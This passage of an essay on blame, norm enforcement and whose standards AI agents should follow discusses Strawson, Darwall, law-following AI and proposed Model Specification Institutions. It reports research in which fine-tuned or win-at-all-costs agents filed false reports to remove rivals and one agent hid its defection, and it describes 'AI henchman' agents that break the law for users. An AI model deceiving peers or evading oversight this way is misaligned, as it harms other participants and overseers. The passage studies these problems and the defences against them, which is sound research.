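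In August the leader of the governing bloc in the Senate said the bloc would amend the bill to require responsible humans. A month later, experts quoted in El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026) were still criticizing the bill. One complained that it did not specify the insurance, the jointly liable human committee or the off switch that appear in the academic proposal behind it.

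### Blame without recognition

Suppose an agent delivers late, forfeits its bond to the buyer and never delivers late again. On one view of accountability, nobody has yet answered for the late delivery, even though the buyer has been compensated and the agent's conduct has improved.

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson compared a man who treads on your hand by accident with one who does it out of contempt. Both may hurt equally, but you will resent the second man in a way you won't resent the first. Strawson thought resentment expresses a demand for a reasonable degree of goodwill. People drop this demand when they deal with a small child or someone severely deranged, and think instead about how to manage, treat or train them. Strawson called this the objective attitude. He was replying in part to philosophers who justified blame by its useful effects on behaviour.

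Stephen Darwall argues in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) that blaming someone assumes he can recognise your authority to make a demand and act because of it. If someone is standing on your foot, you might get him to move by threatening him or by persuading him that pain is bad. When you blame him, you make a demand and claim the authority to make it. Someone who could respond only to threats would not be a suitable person to blame, even if threats got him to move.

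On a behavioural account, an agent can be held to account if it adjusts reliably to sanctions. Buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's boycott model don't care whether the seller thinks their complaint is legitimate, as long as he expects to lose money by ignoring it. The model was meant to explain order, not blame, so it conflicts with Darwall only if someone claims that accountability is nothing more than deterrence.

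Strawson's account implies that people should take the objective attitude to an agent that adjusts its behaviour without recognising any demand. They may fine it, retrain it or switch it off, but resenting it makes no more sense than resenting a faulty brake. Gibbard thought that guilt soothes anger, so an apology from an agent that feels no guilt would do little to soothe the victim. The victim can reasonably blame the people who built or deployed the agent if they were careless, because they can recognise a demand.

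Liability shields are open to objection even if victims are fully compensated. A well-funded AI company could pay every victim while the member who set it up never had to explain himself in court and could ignore any victims who blamed him.

The law often sanctions those who may not meet Darwall's condition. Courts fine companies and convict psychopaths, some of whom may see moral demands only as obstacles. These sanctions are often enough to keep order, but they fail when nobody can see the breach. The agent that hid its contribution in 30 rounds might have contributed if it had recognised the other players' demand. A group that includes such agents has to monitor them more closely than it monitors people who accept its standards.

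It is unclear whether any current AI agent recognises demands. A language model can explain why a court order is legitimate and a blackmailer's threat is not, but it may have learned only how people talk about legitimacy. An experimenter could give an agent two orders with the same penalty, one from a court and one from a blackmailer, and then tell it that neither penalty still applies. An agent that responds only to penalties should stop obeying both orders. If the agent kept obeying only the court, legitimacy would evidently affect its behaviour. Darwall could still ask whether the agent was moved by the court's authority or had merely been trained to sort orders this way, and it is hard to see how a behavioural test could settle that question.

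### Agents as enforcers

In the boycott model, both buyers had to boycott the seller to deter him. Suppose buyer B has an agent do her purchasing, and it considers only price and quality. If the seller cheats buyer A, A stops buying for a period, but B's agent keeps buying. The seller then earns 117 tokens by cheating and 114 by staying honest, so he cheats. As more buyers use agents like this, human sellers have less reason to comply, even if the agents never break a rule.

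Hadfield suggests that one reason for an agent to punish what others punish is that they will probably punish it if it doesn't. But this works only if they notice when it fails to punish and can penalize it or its owner. B profits when her agent keeps buying, so she has a reason to instruct it to do so, and the second free-rider problem returns.

Artificial agents could make enforcement easier. An agent can check a seller's record before every purchase, which few people would bother to do. A firm would have to decide only once that its agents will refuse sellers found by a court to have cheated. But agents could act on false accusations just as easily.

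Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what happens when agents can report one another. They simulated three competitive settings, each lasting 15 rounds:

- *Social media.* Between 16 and 64 agents advertise products and compete for the votes of 64 simulated users. The norms forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
- *Chatbots.* Agents answer the same request in pairs, and five simulated users vote for the better answer. The norms forbid harmful content and violations of privacy.
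- *Fishing.* Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake where overfishing can destroy the stock. The norms require sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

All the agents received the norms in writing, but half of the agents were "bad". Some of these were models that the researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Others had instructions to win at all costs, and some of these also had hints or direct orders to misuse the reporting system.

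Under the simplest rule, any report removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing more. In the social media and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were false much more often than the good agents' reports. Good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. The power to punish did little to support the norm, as with the players in Muscat who fined contributors.

In the fishing setting, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think these agents reported strategically, since an advertiser gains from removing any rival, while a fishing agent gains most from removing those who overfish. The reports may also have been more accurate because agents could see everyone's catch in the fishing setting, but only the most popular posts in the advertising setting. Only bad agents wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate competitors,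 which also supports the strategic explanation. Agents merely told to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishing setting that most agents were gone within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried having a small language model check each report before anyone was removed. This helped, but liars could report again. Removing any agent whose report failed the check stopped that, but it also removed good agents who had made honest mistakes.

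Their other approach tracked how reliable each reporter was. A reporter with v confirmed reports and f rejected ones has a reliability of (2 + v)/(3 + v + f), so everyone starts at two thirds. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to a suspicion score for the accused, and the model checks the case only when that score reaches two thirds. A newcomer can therefore trigger a check alone, but if her first report is rejected, her reliability falls to one half and she needs someone else to report the same agent.

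Under this formula, a liar can protect her reliability by mixing in true reports. After ten true and ten false reports, her reliability is still 52%. Ye and Steinhardt therefore made each false report count for more than the one before. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on, her reliability falls to about 7%.

The table shows how well each method removed violators while sparing compliant agents, when the bad agents were fine-tuned. Higher scores are better, and random removal would score 1.

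| Method | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove reporters whose reports fail | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Track reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Track reliability with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. In eight of the 12, they also needed less checking than examining every report. Removing reporters whose reports failed worked best against agents with direct orders to abuse the system, scoring 6.83 in the chatbot setting. But it did worse than random removal against fine-tuned agents in the same setting, so it is a risky choice when the type of bad agent is unknown.

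Escalating penalties could cause problems over a longer period, because the formula counts every past mistake permanently. Suppose the checker rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports. After 200 reports, the agent has a reliability of about 54% and can no longer trigger a check alone. Fifteen rounds were probably too few for this to matter much. Even so, escalation scored well below simple tracking in the fishing setting, where most reports were accurate. Letting old mistakes expire would help honest agents, but it would also help liars who wait between lies.

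The experiments also do not show whether agents would give up anything to enforce a norm. Under the simplest rule, agents gave up nothing by reporting, and removing a rival could benefit the reporter even when the report was true. Buyer B's agent, by contrast, would have to give up a profitable purchase. The reliability score also depends on the identity systems discussed earlier. A liar whose score has fallen to 7% can return to two thirds by registering under a new name, and a removed agent can come back the same way.

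The agents in these simulations did not disagree about the norms, because they all received the same written list and a single language model decided who had broken them. Ann, Ben and Carla accept different excuses for keeping one's tokens. If the checker used Ann's list, which accepts illness as an excuse, it would reject Ben's report of a player who kept tokens while ill. After a few such reports, the system would treat Ben as a liar, even though he sincerely thinks illness is no excuse.

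## Who sets the standards that artificial agents follow

When agents act for real firms and governments instead of in a simulation, someone has to decide whose judgment of right and wrong they follow.

Suppose an agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, which has told it to go by price, quality and reliability. The agent deals with thousands of suppliers, too many for anyone to check each decision. A local elected official messages the agent, urging the retailer to stop buying from a supplier who does good work but opposed the official's re-election. The retailer's instructions don't mention officials or elections.

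A human buyer might ignore the message, warn her manager or call a newspaper. What the agent does depends on where its standards come from. They could come from people's preferences, a more structured account of what people value, principles its developer wrote, the law, or an institution it consults before acting.

### Preferences

Developers already train language models on preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the ones they chose. The best argument for this method is that the people who will live with an agent's decisions should determine how it behaves, and developers can ask them without defending a theory of morality. Economists have similarly used preferences to design kidney exchanges and methods of assigning pupils to schools.

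Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that preferences mix values with everything else that influences a choice. Suppose the retailer's human buyers have received such messages before and usually gave in, because the official also decides on the retailer's building permits. An agent trained on their choices would learn to drop the supplier. The choices look the same whether the buyers thought dropping the supplier was right or were afraid to refuse. Economists have tried to clean up such data, for example by leaving out choices influenced by addiction. But someone still has to judge which influences disqualify a choice, and they can't do that from the preferences alone.

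Asking the public instead of the buyers would remove the fear, but the answer would depend on what they were asked. Suppose every resident voted, the official won 55% of the vote, and all his voters want the supplier to lose the contract, but 80% of residents think officials shouldn't tell shops whom to buy from. At least 35% of residents then hold both views, and counting preferences can't show which view the agent should follow. In Gibbard's account of discussion, their neighbours would point out the inconsistency, and they would have to give up one view or explain why this supplier is an exception. A ranking leaves out such reasons, so the agent can't apply them to the next case.

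### Written principles

Some developers write down how their models should behave and why. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between guiding a model with clear rules and cultivating its judgment. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand the reasons for good behaviour so that they can apply broad principles in new situations. Anthropic also sets hard constraints, such as never giving significant help to an attack with biological weapons. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) connects the document with the aim of AI that more people can understand and help shape.

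An agent with good judgment doesn't need a rule about officials. It could work out that this official is using his position to punish an opponent and that the retailer might not want to take part, and ask before acting. Building an agent with such judgment is more realistic than it used to be. Leibo and colleagues recall that safety researchers in 2016 worried about how to make a cleaning robot throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Those researchers expected to have to build this distinction into the robot's goals, but a language model has already learned that a phone probably belongs to someone.

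Edelman and colleagues reply that unstructured text leaves too much open to interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean giving them to her, refusing so that she learns, or explaining the ideas without the answers. The retailer's agent could help by keeping a good supplier or by staying on good terms with the official. Developers can add a sentence to settle one case, but they can't reliably predict how it will affect others. This is a serious problem for anyone who has to verify an agent's behaviour. It is less serious for principles stated with their reasons, because the reasons supply some of the structure that Edelman and colleagues find missing.

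The developer's authority is a separate problem. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 case in which Google tried to make the images generated by Gemini more diverse. Gemini then produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple, though it drew couples of other races. Google said it had not intended this, but many people concluded that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products.

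Publishing the principles lets outsiders who understand them object, but it doesn't give them a vote on the content. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, argues that if Anthropic considers its constitution inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version better suited to the public.

### Existing law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that agents should serve their users only within the law. They contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law for its user whenever it expects to get away with it. Their proposal relies on the ability of language models to read statutes and court decisions, look up changes in the law and consult a lawyer in hard cases, whereas earlier scholars imagined translating a few legal rules into computer code.

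O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to a developer's values mainly because of its legitimacy. In a democracy, elected representatives make the law and independent courts interpret it. People also agree much more about where to find the law than about where to find the right ethics, and courts can settle disputes about what the law means. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that law is enough by itself or that agents must obey all of it. They care most about central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and think the case for law-following agents is strongest where agents exercise government power. A later report by O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), cautiously describes the technology as "plausibly desirable".

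The law would probably leave the retailer's agent free to do what the official wants. In the United States, a private retailer can generally choose its suppliers. An official who threatens a business to make it punish a political opponent may be violating the Constitution, but a polite request is not a threat. A law-following agent buying for the city would have to refuse, because American governments generally may not drop a contractor to punish him for his politics.

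Even when the law covers a case, an agent needs a way to decide what the law requires. If it relies on its own reading, it may reach conclusions that no court would accept. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many legal questions about what governments may do never reach a court. The prediction would also have to ignore the agent's chances of escaping punishment by hiding the evidence, bribing the judge or obtaining a pardon, since none of these makes an act lawful.

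O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods often fail to make models follow any standard reliably. This problem affects every source of standards, so it is no reason to prefer a developer's principles to the law. Hernandez Delgado (2025) examines the proposal's technical feasibility and legal basis in *The Law-Following AI Framework*.

### Richer models of value

Edelman and colleagues want a "thick model of value", which would include the reasons behind people's preferences and have more structure than plain text. Such a model restricts what can count as a value or a norm. It might accept only criteria that people consider part of living well, or only norms that a community practises. It might also require that a new value improve on an old one, for example by addressing something the old one overlooked.

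One method, described as an early example, uses a language model to interview people about difficult choices. In one case, participants considered how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. The interviewer asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, such as whether it was kind or supportive. The method counts these criteria as values only if people don't hold them merely as a means to something else. Asking for preferences might simply have produced votes for or against abortion, and asking for principles might have produced slogans.

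In the retailer's case, the interviewer could ask the buyers what they attend to when someone powerful wants them to end a contract. They might mention whether the supplier has done good work, and whether people can oppose an official without losing their livelihood. They might also mention the building permit, but the official's goodwill would not count as a value because they want it only as a means to that permit. This is better than training the agent on the buyers' past choices, because the agent could learn what they care about without learning to copy their fear.

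However, some residents may sincerely believe that loyalty to an elected leader is part of living well, and their view passes the same test. Edelman and colleagues suggest looking for a broader value that explains when each of two conflicting values matters. For example, respect for someone can explain when to be honest with her and when to be tactful. That works if both sides recognise the broader value. If they don't, someone still has to decide between the conflicting values, and a theory of what values look like doesn't establish who that should be.

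Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations. They also stress that a well-designed agent is not enough if the institutions around it work against it. As long as the official can hold up the retailer's permits, the retailer has a reason to overrule an agent that stands by the supplier.

### Incomplete instructions and changing norms

Suppose replacing the supplier would cost the retailer $30,000, but the official hints that doing so would bring a faster permit worth $50,000. An agent that only maximises savings will drop the supplier, for a net gain to the retailer of $20,000. The retailer might have forbidden this if it had thought of it.

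Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what to do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, since nobody can foresee everything and writing down more cases eventually isn't worth the trouble. Employees fill the gaps with customs and laws from outside the contract, but these have gaps too. For example, a norm against political favours doesn't settle what to do if an official says that a supplier mistreats his workers. Norms can also change after an agent has learned them. Critics conclude that no fixed standard can guide an agent adequately, however carefully people choose it.

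This is a strong argument against a list of rules or a set of preferences that developers collect once and never update. It is weaker against written principles, because their defenders expect the model to use judgment where the text does not cover a case, and they revise the text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) call the Model Spec a "living document" and report an August 2026 revision that clarified some guidance and removed some outdated guidance. The argument is weaker still against law-following agents, because they would look up the current law, and courts already exist to fill its gaps.

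Agents that use judgment to fill the same gap, however, may reach different conclusions. One retailer's agent may treat the official's message as corrupt, while another's treats it as ordinary local politics. If the second agent drops the supplier, the official can reward its retailer and hold up the other retailer's permit. Retailers can resist him together only if their agents classify his request the same way. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers needed a common institution for the same reason. A developer could make all its own agents agree by revising their principles, but the agents would then be following the developer's view of local politics.

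Some standards should also stay fixed. A prohibition on helping with biological weapons would be much less effective if an agent could set it aside whenever the people around it approved of an attack.

### Asking an institution

The researchers who defined normative competence propose that agents consult new public bodies, which they call Model Specification Institutions. Each would have four main parts:

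- *A panel of people*, such as a citizens' assembly, an expert panel or a jury, which deliberates about what agents may do.
- *A Model Specification Document*, in which the panel states its standards and which it keeps up to date.
- *Training material*, consisting of examples of acceptable conduct and reward models, which score an agent's behaviour by the panel's standards.
- *An online service* that agents can query when they are unsure how the standards apply.

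AI companies have already asked members of the public for suggestions about how models should behave, but the companies chose whom to ask. The panels would be more like juries, which a court selects under rules that the parties to a case don't control.

In the supplier's case, a retailers' association could set up such an institution, which retailers could choose to join. Its document could commit members' agents to ignoring political pressure when they choose suppliers. The agent could then refuse the official's request, and the retailer could point to a rule that also binds its competitors. If the official instead alleged unfair labour practices, the agent could send the question to the online service, which would pass it to a human jury or predict what a jury would say. The institution would keep comparing its predictions with real juries' verdicts. A government could run a similar service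 that tells agents whether a court order is valid.

Part of this already exists in a simpler form. Online platforms check images against shared registries of known child abuse material, so each platform doesn't have to classify every image itself. But those registries only cover material that someone has already classified. The proposed institutions would have to judge new and disputed cases within seconds, which is possible with a prediction but not with a jury.

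### Unjust, divided and captured communities

If the retailer's agent had worked in Mississippi in 1950, it would have learned from local sanctions and the law to help enforce segregation. Defenders of the proposal can reply that they want agents to support democratic communities, in which institutions respect everyone's equal worth and answer to all their members. Mississippi was not such a community, since it kept most Black residents from voting. But this reply relies on a moral standard that someone must apply before the agent defers to anybody. The example is therefore a sound objection to deferring to whatever a community enforces. It doesn't show that a developer would have chosen better standards, because a developer in 1950 might have shared the community's prejudice.

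Communities also disagree, both internally and with one another. If a supplier's salesperson makes hostile remarks about a racial group, one community may want agents to refuse to do business with him, while another thinks a salesperson's opinions should be irrelevant to trade. Leibo and colleagues argue that societies hold together because they have ways of resolving conflicts among people who want different things, not because their members share an objective, and that trying to align everyone may mean imposing one group's values on the rest. This favours an institution with a procedure for reaching decisions over an attempt to discover what "the community" values. But the retailer, the supplier and the customers may all be in different places, so someone must first decide whose institution has jurisdiction.

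The official could also try to capture the institution. If it chooses juries of 12 at random and his allies make up 30% of the eligible people, they will have a majority on only about 4% of juries. But if one person appoints the panel, the official needs to influence only that person. Thousands of agents would then change their conduct at once, so he would gain more than he could have from human buyers, whom he would have had to persuade one by one. O'Keefe and colleagues see a similar danger in law-following agents if one district judge's ruling could change how all of them interpret the law.

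Several institutions would limit this damage, since the official would have to capture each one. But retailers could then choose the institution with the fewest demands, and agents following different institutions would no longer punish the same conduct. A group that wants its agents to enforce one standard has to accept some risk of capture, though random selection and published reasons can reduce it.

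### Whether agents may shape the norms they follow

People influence norms by criticising them, breaking them and refusing to enforce them. O'Keefe and colleagues think that some disobedience is probably necessary for law to develop. If agents never disobey, people lose one way to discover that a rule is bad. But a retailer is unlikely to want its purchasing agent to break rules in protest.

Model Specification Institutions proposes that agents help enforce a community's norms without acting as citizens with political views of their own. An agent should not, for instance, press its trading partners to support a party. These roles are hard to separate in the salesperson's case, because some residents would see an agent that refuses his business as enforcing a norm, while others would see it as taking sides. A reasonable compromise would let an agent report that a standard is working badly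 and explain why, while people decide whether to change it.

Agents would still influence norms under this compromise. If they make most of a town's purchases and routinely drop suppliers whom officials dislike, residents will come to expect it, and on Bicchieri's account such expectations help determine which norms people follow. Agents can also influence the values people report. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation, it is hard to tell whether a user already wanted something or accepted the model's suggestion. Their own example of a thick model carries this risk because it relies on interviews conducted by a language model. Researchers could measure this influence by having several models with different leanings interview similar groups of people. If the groups reported different values, the interviewers would be supplying some of them.

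Agents can also develop conventions among themselves. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play a naming game much like the one Centola and colleagues gave people. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds. Whole populations settled on a shared name without central direction. Populations could also favour particular names even when individual agents had no initial preference among them. A committed minority could overturn an established choice.

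The favoured names show that testing agents one at a time may not reveal what they will do together. Purchasing agents might each treat controversial suppliers fairly in a test but start avoiding them once the agents interact. The experiment doesn't show that this would happen, because its agents only had to agree on a name, any name would work, and no human had a stake in the result. A closer test would give a population of purchasing agents a choice between fair and unfair conventions with equal rewards, to see which one they adopted.

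### Institutions that need fewer people

Basu argued that a state depends on its officials' cooperation. If so, a ruler has a problem when enough of them refuse. Suppose an unlawful order needs ten clerks, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 65%. If ten copies of one agent replace the clerks, they will probably all obey or all refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that a government relying on AI henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny than one relying on people.

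O'Keefe and colleagues propose building agents that refuse unlawful orders, which such agents might do more reliably than frightened clerks. But in the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents to refuse orders that rest on such an interpretation. If the agents had to accept it, a president could get them to treat an order as lawful by having a lawyer declare it so, while a human clerk might still resign over the same order.

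Agents could reduce the need for consent in another way. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, an institution has to protect the interests of the people whose help it needs to punish offenders. If agents do the punishing and follow the institution automatically, it needs less help from people and has less reason to protect their interests. Elections and courts would still restrain it, but ordinary people could no longer do so by refusing to enforce its judgments. Model Specification Institutions are meant to keep people in control through democratic procedures, but this depends on whether those procedures still work once most daily decisions are automatic.

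Human juries could check a sample of those decisions. Suppose the service's predictions normally agree with juries in 95% of cases, and someone tampers with the service so that agreement falls to 80%. In a random sample of 100 cases, juries would then disagree with about 20 predictions instead of 5, and the institution would probably notice. But the official wants to harm only one supplier. If that supplier's cases make up one in 10,000, a sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including any. A right to learn why the agent dropped him, and to put his case to people who could overrule it, would protect the supplier better.
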